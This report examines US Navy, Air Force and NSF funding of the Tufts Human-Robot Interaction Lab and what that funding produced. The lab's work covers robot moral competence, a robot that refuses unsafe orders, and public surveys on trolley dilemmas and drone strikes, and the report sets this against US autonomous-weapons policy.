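# US military funding of the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory and its work on robot ethics

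## Who pays for the Tufts lab's research, and for what?

The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory (HRI Lab) is part of the computer science department at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Its members work on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, learn from people during a task and, according to Tufts University, account for their behaviour "with recourse to norms and ethical principles". Norms here are written or unwritten rules about what a community requires, permits or forbids in a given situation. Matthias Scheutz directs the lab. He has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Vienna and another in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana University, according to Tufts HRI Lab's *Our Team*. Scheutz has worked for more than twenty years on DIARC, a robot software architecture that joins perception, language, planning and action, and the lab has used it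 on successive grants.

Much of the money for this research comes from the US military. The main military sponsor is the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which pays universities and companies for science and technology research. ONR has practical uses for robots that can work with people. Its programme on human interaction with autonomous systems lists affordable humanoid robots that could help with maintenance, inspection and fire-fighting aboard ships, and "agile robotic squad teammates" for dangerous operations in cities. The lab has also had support from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), the Air Force's basic research office, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for basic research in computing and engineering.

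### How a MURI grant works

Two of the lab's large ONR grants came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department program for problems that cut across academic disciplines. Each year the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force publish a list of topics, and teams drawn from several universities compete for an award on one of them. The military therefore chooses the question, and the researchers propose the method and the team. A program officer at the funding agency, who shapes the research program and oversees its grants, then follows the project.

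The agency pays in instalments, so the figure in a press release is a planned total. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, AFOSR started a comparable 60-month MURI grant at the University of Missouri with $1.5 million in July 2019 and gradually raised the total to $7,500,312, while the end date slipped by a year to June 2025.

MURI grants fund basic research, which universities normally publish without restriction. The Tufts HRI Lab's page about the 2014 grant lists dozens of conference papers and journal articles. The team also committed to releasing much of its reasoning software as open source.

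### The Navy's two team grants

The table lists the research awards that involve Scheutz or the lab and have a reasonably clear sponsor. It leaves out contracts to Scheutz's company. "Unknown" means that no figure was found.

| Sponsor and award number | Project | Period | Who shares the money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR (MURI) | Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots | Five years from 2014 | Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, with Georgetown and Yale | $7.5 million |
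| ONR (MURI) | SUCCESS, on robot self-assessment | Five years from 2018 | Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, UMass Lowell, Tufts | $7.5 million |
| AFOSR, FA9550-18-1-0465 | Enabling Trusted Human-Like Artificial Teammates | From 2018, by its number | Investigators all at Tufts | Unknown |
| AFOSR, FA9550-23-1-0425 | Title unknown; paid for part of a 2026 paper on norms | From 2023, by its number | Unknown | Unknown |
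| NSF-led robotics initiative | Robot mediators for people with Parkinson's disease | Unknown | Tufts, Georgia Tech | Unknown |
| NSF | Assistive robots that disabled users can adapt | Under way in 2022 | Investigators all at Tufts | Unknown |
| NSF, 2535195 | Center for Human and Robot Co-Adaptation | September 2026 to August 2031 | UT Austin and five other universities, Tufts among them | $29,999,998 |

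The best-known award is for research on moral competence, which the project uses to mean the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about a community's norms. Tufts announced it in May 2014 under the title *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), with Scheutz as principal investigator. The program officer was Paul Bello, who ran ONR's cognitive science program and linked the grant to how fast automation was advancing. Bello later published with Scheutz, including a 2022 paper on robot gaze listed in *Matthias Scheutz*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp.

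The universities divided the work by discipline. At Brown, the psychologist Bertram Malle set out to model moral competence in humans, which Stacey (2014), in an interview with Malle for the university, called "an essential first step". Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) worked on formal logic, and its RAIR Lab took on the higher-level reasoning a robot would need if, for example, it had a duty to help two injured soldiers but carried only one health pack. Tufts supplied DIARC, the framework the other parts had to fit into, and did much of the experimental work on how people respond to robots.

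Accounts differ on how many universities were on the team. The HRI Lab counts five, and the trade outlet Naval Technology also listed Georgetown and Yale among the recipients of the $7.5 million. But Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) lists John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale as consultants. The difference matters for the money because a consultant usually takes a modest fee, while a partner laboratory has to pay students and staff.

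IBTimes India reported that the $7.5 million would run over five years, or $1.5 million a year for the whole team. An even split would have given $500,000 a year to each of the three main universities, or $300,000 to each of five. Such sums cover university overheads as well as salaries, student stipends and equipment. These figures are only illustrations, because Tufts's actual share is not known, and as the lead institution it may well have had more than a third. But saying that the Navy gave Scheutz's lab $7.5 million to build moral robots credits one lab with the budget of several.

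Another ONR grant funded Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success (SUCCESS), a project Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced on 15 May 2018. It addresses robots' inability to predict whether they will manage a task, tell how it is going, or explain afterwards why it went wrong. Tufts University's *Creating self-assessment in robots* names ONR as the sponsor and puts the project's total funding at $7.5 million over five years.

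Aguirre (2018), writing for UMass Lowell in *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*, reported that the university's share was $1.2 million. That was 16 per cent of the $7.5 million, or about $240,000 a year, for one of four partners. UMass Lowell hosted part of the testing and had its own principal investigator, Holly Yanco. The award was one of 24 that the MURI programme made that year. The remaining $6.3 million went to Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young and Tufts. If they shared it equally, each received $2.1 million, or $420,000 a year. Carnegie Mellon may have received more, because its Robotics Institute also hosted integration and testing, and hosts tend to receive extra money for such costs.

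### The Air Force, and a project without a named sponsor

The AFOSR grants have had far less press, but they could matter as much to the lab's budget. Scheutz leads the project on artificial teammates with five co-investigators. Tufts University's *Artificial teammates* lists all of them at Tufts, in departments ranging from biomedical engineering to psychology, and names no partner university. If no other university was involved, the full award stayed at Tufts and could have brought it more than its share of either MURI, even if the total was well below $7.5 million. The team set out to collect data from people in virtual and physical settings, train machine-learning systems to classify their mental states, and use the results in robots that plan and communicate with human partners.

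AFOSR was still funding the lab's research on norms when its 2026 papers came out. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab, Gervits and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use social norms to work out which object a speaker means, and it credits AFOSR grant FA9550-23-1-0425 with part of the funding. This credit is the clearest evidence of a current military sponsor, but it covers only one paper. The lab published at least ten others in 2025 and 2026, on subjects from robot manipulation to the safety guardrails of language models, and AFOSR did not necessarily fund them all.

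Another large line of the lab's work, on open-world novelty, studies how a robot or software agent can detect unforeseen changes in its surroundings and adapt to them. One test is a crafting task in the video game Minecraft. Tufts HRI Lab's *Funded Projects* describes the research without naming its sponsor. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, is a good guess. Its *SAIL-ON* programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) has almost the same name and sought AI that could cope with the changing conditions troops face. The table omits the project because this similarity does not establish that DARPA funded it.

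### Civilian grants and the company

NSF has mostly funded work on robots for care and the home. R&D World listed Scheutz, the Tufts researcher Linda Tickle-Degnen and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech among the winners in an NSF-led robotics initiative. Their project proposed a robot go-between for people with facial masking, a loss of facial expression in Parkinson's disease that can lead others to misread them. In a later project, Short, Sinapov and Scheutz (2022) worked on assistive robots that disabled people could modify for themselves. Elaine Short leads that project and Scheutz is a co-investigator, so the grant is not solely the HRI Lab's. The Tufts Daily reported that NSF also gave Scheutz and the doctoral student Vasanth Sarathy a $26,000 prize in 2020. The prize, one of four grand prizes from about 800 entries, was for a research idea and did not fund a research programme.

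In August 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) made a much larger award, for the Center for Human and Robot Co-Adaptation, which will study how people and assistive robots adjust to each other over months and years. The University of Texas at Austin leads the centre and holds the award, and Scheutz is one of four co-investigators. In its award record, NSF estimates the total at $29,999,998 through August 2031 and has so far committed $5,999,999. UT Austin's *UT To Lead NSF Center That Will Study How Robots and People* lists 39 researchers at six universities, with Amazon, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA among the industry collaborators. Six million dollars a year is about $154,000 per researcher, before the cost of equipping test sites in hospitals or care homes. Tufts's share is again unknown. Some of the centre's research is on how robots can reason about a community's norms, so a civilian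 agency now also funds the subject that the Navy paid Scheutz's team to study in 2014.

Scheutz is also president and chief executive of Thinking Robots, a small firm that sells software for giving robots tasks in natural language. Inknowvation's *Thinking Robots Inc*, a profile in a database of small-business awards, dates the company to 2010 and puts its staff at five to nine people. Two of its government contracts came under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies buy early-stage research from small firms:

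- The Navy paid $69,972 between October 2010 and August 2011 for work on spoken or written dialogue with autonomous ground vehicles, under contract N00014-11-M-0023, as Inknowvation's *Natural Language Dialogue for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* records.
- NASA paid $149,945 between July 2022 and January 2023 for a software architecture to take over routine tasks on deep-space missions, under contract 80NSSC22PB225, which Inknowvation's *TRACS* covers.

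The prefix N00014 is ONR's contracting code, so ONR was paying for research at Scheutz's company more than three years before the moral competence grant. The principal investigator, Paul Schermerhorn, was publishing with Scheutz on human-robot teams at the time. But the money went to the company, and the contract does not show whether ONR was also supporting Scheutz's university research before 2014. Scheutz has also written papers on human-robot teams in space with Terry Fong, a NASA roboticist, but co-authorship is not evidence of a NASA grant to the lab.

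### How much of the money is military?

Military sponsors seem to have paid for most of the lab's big projects from 2014 until September 2026. The only large awards with a known total in that period were the Navy's two ONR team grants, which come to $15 million. The lab also had military grants from AFOSR and civilian grants from the NSF for care robots, but people outside the agencies and universities can't easily find out how much these were worth, so any percentage for the military share would be a guess. The NSF centre, which began in September 2026, has $30 million. Adding that to the ONR grants would make the lab's funding look two-thirds civilian, which is misleading because most of the centre's money will go to other universities and has still to be paid out.

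According to a speaker's profile for the Robotics Summit, an industry conference, Scheutz was principal investigator or co-investigator on government and industry grants worth more than $30 million over fifteen years, or about $2 million a year. If the total counts team grants in full, as such profiles often do, the two MURIs make up as much as half of it, and much of the money never reached Tufts.

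It is unclear whether the lab lost any grants in the federal research cuts of 2025 and 2026. It still won new federal funding, since the NSF award dates from 25 August 2026.

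## Why did the Navy want robots that can reason about right and wrong?

ONR was paying for research on the ethics of military robots several years before the 2014 grant to Tufts and its partners. In December 2008, Lin, Bekey and Abney gave the office *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a long report on the subject from California Polytechnic State University. They concentrated on lethal robots, which they expected to be the most contentious, and set aside medical ones, such as a machine for carrying injured soldiers out of combat.

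Lin and colleagues argued first that battlefield robots could save soldiers' lives by searching caves or clearing roadside bombs. One robot might also do the work of many soldiers without tiring. Robots would not feel the stress or desire for revenge that leads some soldiers to commit war crimes, and they could report abuses by the people around them. But Lin and colleagues also worried about malfunctions, hacking, and who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. A robot that recorded everything could damage trust within a squad, and one with ethical rules might refuse a legitimate order.

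Lin and colleagues wanted to guide the research and prevent a public backlash against it. They set a modest target, a robot that behaves better than human soldiers. They thought it might be enough for the robot to obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fight. ONR's next big investment in the subject was aimed at situations that such rules don't settle.

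### What ONR asked for, and what it told the press

The Tufts grant almost certainly came from "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", a topic the Office of Naval Research advertised in 2012 in its *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*. Paul Bello, later the grant's program officer, was in charge of the topic. It offered up to $1.5 million a year for five years, which matches the $7.5 million award.

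ONR wanted researchers to extend cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how people think, to make commonsense moral judgments and explain them. It was especially interested in cases where norms such as the rules of warfare do not determine a single course of action. For demonstrations, it suggested planning around wounded teammates, perhaps during damage control aboard a ship or while evacuating casualties from the front line. The topic description has nothing about weapons or targeting.

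One motive that got little attention in the press was trust. The Office of Naval Research wanted to know whether people would trust a machine more if its moral judgments varied somewhat, as human ones do, and if it gave commonsense explanations. The alternatives were machines that strictly added up costs and benefits or applied a strict set of permissions and prohibitions. The question had practical importance because the Navy hoped to put robots in teams with sailors.

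Bello gave reporters a broader account, which the news site Defense One covered most fully. Its article, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014), quoted Bello's worry that automation was advancing faster than the ethics and law around it. Google's self-driving cars were already legal in several states while researchers were still "playing catch-up", and Bello did not want the military to be in the same position when lives were at stake. Bello added that even unarmed robots might have to make moral decisions, such as whom to evacuate or treat first after a disaster.

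In WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Bello said that rules of engagement and humanitarian law are explicit but do not cover every situation, and that people rely on "moral common sense" in the gray areas.

The uses Bello described to the press sounded more civilian than those in the call. He told Tucker that the systems had much broader use in first response, search and rescue, and medicine. The reporter for WORLD added firefighting and described the tasks as non-combat. These uses are compatible with the call, since a robot that can decide whom to treat first in an earthquake could do so on a damaged warship. But someone who read only the press coverage could have missed that ONR's own examples were a warship and a front line. Bello also told Tucker that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table", meaning robots in a war zone, which left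 open whether they might be armed.

### The robot medic

The Tufts announcement, *Teaching robots right from wrong*, illustrated the problem with a battlefield example from Scheutz. A robot medic has orders to take urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way, it meets a Marine with a fractured leg. The robot should follow its orders, since patients at the hospital may depend on the medication, and it should also help the Marine, but it cannot do both at once.

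Suppose the robot stops and finds that the Marine could die from internal bleeding in the thigh unless it applies traction, a steady pull on the broken limb. Traction will cause intense pain, so a norm against hurting people conflicts with the duty to save a life.

The lab had a formal way to describe such conflicts. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, a 2014 paper partly funded by the ONR grant, use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They write O for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is physically possible that". A moral dilemma then has three parts:

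OA, OB, ¬◇(A ∧ B)

In the formulas, the agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. For the medic, A is delivering the medication without delay and B is treating the Marine. The formulas make the conflict explicit but do not show which duty should take priority.

A further principle, that "ought" implies "can", sometimes helps. Scheutz and Malle describe a care robot that must get a supervisor's permission before giving a patient painkillers but cannot reach the supervisor. Under this principle, the robot has no duty to get permission that it cannot get, so it may give the drug and justify the decision afterwards. The medic's case is harder because it could either deliver the medication or treat the Marine, but not both, and the principle doesn't determine which duty it should drop.

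Ranking the duties in advance could lead the robot to make the wrong choice. The Marine could die for the sake of a delivery that could have waited an hour if orders always came first, and patients at the hospital could die while the robot treated a minor fracture if first aid did. The better choice depends on how soon the hospital needs the medication, how badly the Marine is bleeding and whether anyone else can help. The robot may not know about the bleeding until it has stopped to look.

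Scheutz shows in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that giving a robot a list of forbidden actions can also fail. The robot may avoid those actions by doing nothing, which can itself be wrong. If the designer forbids inaction too, the robot may have no permitted option. It could then choose the action that scores highest on its usual measure of success, but that measure may not reflect how serious each wrong is. For example, the robot might leave a badly wounded person where they are because carrying them would use too much energy.

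Rules might settle the medic's case if a designer anticipated it and set thresholds for blood loss and for the urgency of the delivery. The researchers have a stronger point about unforeseen cases. In the Tufts announcement, Selmer Bringsjord argued that no finite set of rules written beforehand could cover them all. He planned to have robots run a very fast ethical check on every decision and start slower, deeper reasoning when the check found a problem.

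GCN, a trade outlet on government technology, asked Scheutz who would choose the robots' norms. He answered that it was the decision "of those who will deploy the robots", which for a military robot would mean the military. He expected the rules to conform to national and international law.

### The researchers' own reasons

The researchers themselves mostly used civilian examples to explain the work. Bertram Malle, the Brown psychologist on the team, gave Stacey three. A rescue robot hears a child and an older adult crying faintly from earthquake rubble and must choose whom to look for first. A medical robot cannot reach the doctor while a cancer patient begs for more morphine. A self-driving car's drunk owner wants to take the wheel to get a child with seizures to hospital. Malle concluded that once robots have duties of care and make more of their own decisions, "keeping robots amoral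 would simply be unethical."

In the 2014 chapter, Scheutz argues more generally that any decision affecting several people can become a moral dilemma if its consequences change so that every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. A machine doesn't have to be advanced or dangerous to cause harm. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat sitting on it, so that the cat jumps off in fright and sprains an ankle. Another is a self-driving car that can avoid a boy in the road only by hitting a parked car with someone inside.

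The argument shows that such situations can arise almost anywhere, but not how often they arise, which affects how much a maker of vacuum cleaners should spend on moral reasoning. Scheutz also assumes that society will not ban autonomous robots, an option he dismisses in the chapter as unrealistic. If robots are coming anyway, the remaining way to reduce the harm is to give them better moral judgment.

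The chapter also discusses military robots. Its opening paragraph describes future robots as ranging from health care robots to "combat robots on the battlefield". In a later example, a military transport vehicle that is already carrying wounded people decides not to go back behind enemy lines for missing soldiers. Scheutz plainly expected combat robots to exist and to need moral competence, but did not explain how they should decide whom to attack.

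### Does US policy ban autonomous weapons?

Bello also connected the research to weapons policy, writing in *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of slides for other researchers, that the research vision "responds directly" to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. But ONR wanted preliminary proposals by 9 October 2012, and the department didn't issue the directive until 21 November. Bello may have known that it was coming, but it looks more like an added justification than the original reason for the topic. Bello also argued in the slides that targeting should not be the focus of discussion, and listed disaster relief, reconnaissance and medical robots among the other military uses.

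Press coverage of the grant got the directive wrong by reporting a ban that did not exist. Tucker wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots", and Shepp repeated the sentence in *Can You Teach A Robot Right From Wrong?*, on a widely read blog. Tucker also quoted a real restriction, which says that a weapon that loses contact with its operator may not pick new targets. That restriction applies to semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets.

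The directive permits autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, if they meet its conditions. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the conditions do not require a person to approve each shot. The weapons must also pass realistic testing. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

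The Department of Defense reissued the policy in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy.

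The policy came up for revision again on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, Breaking Defense reported. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was less comfortable and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of shortening tests or limiting human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

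In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put some of the policy into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, and the bill tries to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

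### Military interest in machine ethics now

The Senate's requirements are mostly about keeping people in control of machines, while Bello's programme was about what a machine should do in situations its instructions don't cover. The military still funds some research on that question, including the Air Force-supported work on norms at Tufts.

In 2024 DARPA started a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult military situations are and how ready autonomous systems are to handle them. While the Tufts team had set out to build moral reasoning into machines, these benchmarks could help a commander decide where not to use a machine, even if it has no moral reasoning.

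The department has had more trouble applying the principles it already has. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by Congress's watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

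Meanwhile the department is reorganising to get more autonomous systems into use. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach initial operating capability by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" with an enemy.

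## What did the money produce, and how close did it come to weapons?

The moral competence project produced about 50 papers, a theory of what moral competence consists of, and some small robot demonstrations. Little of this work concerns weapons. The main exception is a set of surveys about a missile strike. The researchers asked people what a machine should do, but did not build one.

### What the team promised and delivered

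In the plan published by the Tufts HRI Lab, the team would study the concepts and mental processes behind human moral judgment, express them in formal logic, build the results into DIARC, and finally show robots acting ethically "amid shifting conditions, conflicting goals, and competing values". Bertram Malle described much the same sequence to Stacey, starting with the psychology and ending with a prototype robot.

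The logic was to have several layers. The layer above Selmer Bringsjord's planned fast ethical check would combine deduction with reasoning by analogy. Higher layers would deliberate more, using more expressive logics. Language software would let people add information in English and would turn the robot's reasoning into an argument they could follow.

The theory of moral competence is the clearest result. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) divides moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a vocabulary for talking about them, moral judgment, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication, such as making excuses or apologising. The paper credits ONR grant N00014-14-1-0144 with part of the funding.

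On this account, a robot can be partly competent. It might recognise that someone has broken a rule but be unable to plan its own actions around rules, a combination that Malle and Scheutz also see in young children. The robot needs to choose actions based on its goals and what it knows, and to choose differently after people blame it, but it doesn't need free will in any deep philosophical sense.

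In one of Malle and Scheutz's examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, which about 75 per cent of people judge to be intentional. It was clearly intentional if she was homeless and needed a shirt, but a mistake if she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room. A program has to work out from "forgot" that she didn't mean to take it, and then assign less blame. Malle and Scheutz thought software could make such judgments in a limited range of settings, but their paper is a proposal and describes no working system.

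The other papers on the lab's list cover subjects such as how robots can learn norms from people, what they should do when norms conflict, and how they can learn a task from spoken instructions. Two won best paper awards at conferences. But the list includes papers from 2011 and 2012, before the grant began, so it is a poor guide to what the Navy paid for, and a paper's own acknowledgement is better evidence.

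It is harder to tell whether the team ever combined the parts into one system. The lab's project page still describes the release of the reasoning software as a future plan. It lists no final technical report, and a search by title and grant number found none. ONR normally requires universities to submit one, so it may well exist. Without it, there is no good way to know whether a robot passed the "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" that were supposed to end the project.

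### How a robot refuses an order

One demonstration from this period is well documented. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, programmed a robot running DIARC to turn down some instructions and say why. They list five conditions for accepting an order:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
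4. **Social role:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey.
5. **Norms:** doing the task would not violate a norm.

Most earlier robots that could refuse at all did so because they lacked the knowledge or the ability. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to cover the social and moral reasons too, and wrote a rule for them:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result the speaker wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. For example, a supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. The permission comes from a safety rule that lets any agent decline a task that could harm someone, including the robot itself.

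In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands facing the edge of a raised surface. A person tells it to sit down and stand up, which it does, and then orders it to walk forward. The robot can walk and the person has the right role to give the order, so it starts its walking routine, which checks its sonar for hazards. The routine stops when the sonar detects no support ahead, and the robot says that this is why it cannot walk.

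The person repeats the order. By now the robot has stored the fact that there is no support ahead, and from this it infers that walking a metre forward could harm it. The safety rule therefore permits it not to walk, so it does not adopt the goal and replies that walking is unsafe. Then the person promises to catch it. The safety rule allows exceptions, and the robot treats the promise as one. It is no longer permitted to refuse, and it walks at the next order.

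The robot accepts the promise without checking it, so a person could get it to walk off the edge by lying. Briggs and Scheutz also wrote the code for its explanations by hand for particular cases. They presented the system as a proof of concept and said it still needed systematic testing, including with people who had not helped build it.

Taken literally, the safety rule would make a robot refuse an order to shoot someone, provided its program included the fact that shooting causes harm. But the rule is only one premise in the program, and the robot's owner could add an exception for enemy soldiers without changing the rest. The check on social roles would also be useful to any armed force, which would want its robots, armed or not, to ignore orders from unauthorized people. The norms that the military gives a robot therefore determine how far the mechanism would restrain it.

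The lab lists this paper among the project's publications, but Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge no funding in it, so it is uncertain whether the Navy paid for the robot that refuses instructions.

### The runaway train

The team also studied what people expect of a robot in a moral dilemma. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about killing one person to save several. In one version, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. A repairman can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill a single miner. In other versions, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" has to decide. The lab also lists this paper among the project's publications.

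In the second experiment, participants learned what the repairman or robot had done and said whether it was morally wrong. Forty-nine per cent thought it wrong for the human to divert the train, but only 13 per cent thought it wrong for the robot. The pattern reversed for doing nothing, which 15 per cent thought wrong for the human and 30 per cent for the robot. People seemed to want a robot to save the greater number and to hold a human more strictly to the rule against killing.

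Scheutz and Malle ran a follow-up with 199 people, reported in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, and the difference disappeared. In the new story, hitting the single miner slows the train down, so the miner's death is the means of rescue. In the original, the death was meant to be a side effect of steering the train away from the wall. People usually find it harder to accept killing someone as a means than as a side effect.

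| Share who judged the decision morally wrong | Human diverts train | Robot diverts train | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 experiment | 49% | 13% | 15% | 30% |
| Follow-up, first agent judged | 39% | 33% | 14% | 18% |

If the participants were evenly divided, about 50 people judged each case in the follow-up. The six-point gap between human and robot for diverting the train would then have a margin of error of about 19 points. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as the original 36 points.

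The reason for the change is uncertain. Scheutz and Malle point out that the original story was slightly ambiguous, so participants may have thought that the human used the miner's death as a means, while the robot caused it only as a side effect. The new story also said that the four miners could be "saved" and "would survive", and this more hopeful wording may have affected the answers. Question order mattered too, as only 14 per cent condemned the human for doing nothing when they judged the human first, but 35 per cent did so after judging a robot that had done nothing. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge no funding in their draft.

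Later research gives more support to the view that people apply similar norms to humans and robots. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put the mine dilemma to 1,002 US adults, and 71.1 per cent said diverting the train was permissible, whether a repairman or a robot did it. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after thirteen studies, though people in those studies blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites another experiment that found no difference between humans and robots in judgments of wrongness. The contrast between 49 and 13 per cent is therefore weak evidence that people want robots to follow a different morality.

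Chen and Xie did find a difference when they reminded people where a robot's behaviour comes from. When the story said that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who thought it was permissible for the robot to divert the train fell from 71.1 to 61.8 per cent. When asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to do so, 62.9 per cent said yes, but the difference from 71.1 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance. People may object to setting a tragic choice as a policy in advance, or to giving the choice to a machine at all. Either objection would apply to a military robot, since someone has to decide beforehand how it will behave.

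### The missile strike

Of the work that credits ONR, *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) comes closest to weapons. It moves the dilemma to a war, where a missile strike on a terrorist compound would risk a child's life and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. In three surveys, the researchers gave people versions in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence (AI) agent makes the decision.

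Seventy-two per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51 per cent were comfortable making them about the drone. The main results exclude participants who were not comfortable.

Among those who remained, more than 80 per cent said the agent should launch the missile, whether it was the pilot, the drone or the AI. Malle and colleagues concluded that people apply the same norms to all three.

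The exclusions make sense if the question is how people judge a machine once they accept it as a moral agent. Someone who thinks a drone is no more to blame than a falling rock can't meaningfully say how much blame it deserves. But the result does not mean that four out of five people want autonomous drones to launch missiles. As a rough illustration, if half the people asked about a drone are excluded and 80 per cent of the rest favour a launch, only about 40 per cent of the original group have said they favour one. Some of those excluded might also have favoured a launch if someone else made the decision.

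The exclusions also weaken the comparison with the human pilot. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but removing half of one group may make them differ. The people who remained in the drone group may have been more at ease with technology, or with military force, than those who judged the pilot. Such a difference could partly explain their agreement about the launch.

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked more directly whether machines should make such choices. In nine studies, people generally did not want them to, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. People were also averse to machines making military decisions. The two papers are compatible, since a person can oppose letting a drone make a decision and still have a view about what it should decide.

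Malle and colleagues found that people blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the agent launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They think this is because people more readily see a human pilot than a machine as part of a social structure that can justify the decision. A commander's approval, for instance, might excuse a pilot more than it would a drone.

The survey samples add further uncertainty, because people who volunteer for such studies are not a random sample of the public, let alone of drone crews or of civilians who live under drones. They also learn the facts from a short story, whereas in a real strike much of the difficulty is finding out whether the building is a terrorist compound and whether a child is inside.

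The researchers nonetheless saw the work as relevant to the debate on autonomous weapons. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, which reused the title of the draft about the miners, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarised research of this kind for the Oxford University Press book *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argued that ordinary people will probably decide whether machines' life-and-death decisions are morally acceptable. Public opinion could affect whether governments use such weapons, but a strike that most people approve of can still break the laws of war.

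### Did any of it reach the military?

The published work seems far from weapons development. None of the roughly 50 titles on the lab's project page mentions weapons or targeting, and many of the papers are about conversation, touch or the care of older people. *AI in the Sky* reports a survey of opinions about a missile strike and contains nothing that would help a drone find or hit a target. The robot in the refusal demonstration was unarmed and rejected an order to walk.

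Some of the research is general enough to have military uses. Software that lets a robot understand spoken orders, check who is giving them and learn new tasks could help run a supply vehicle or an armed one. The Navy's 2010 contract with Scheutz's company shows that the Navy was interested in such software, but not that it put any into service.

Some of the lab's researchers have moved to military research. Gordon Briggs, the first author of the refusal paper, later worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Felix Gervits, who wrote two of the listed papers with Scheutz, went to the Army Research Laboratory. Their later papers list these affiliations. Both took their expertise with them, but their moves do not show that the lab's software went into a military system.

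The Army laboratory has also done its own work on the subject. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note written there by St Amant, Brewer and Fields, is about robots whose decisions have a moral dimension. The note shows that military researchers were interested in the same problem, but it is not evidence that they used anything from Tufts.

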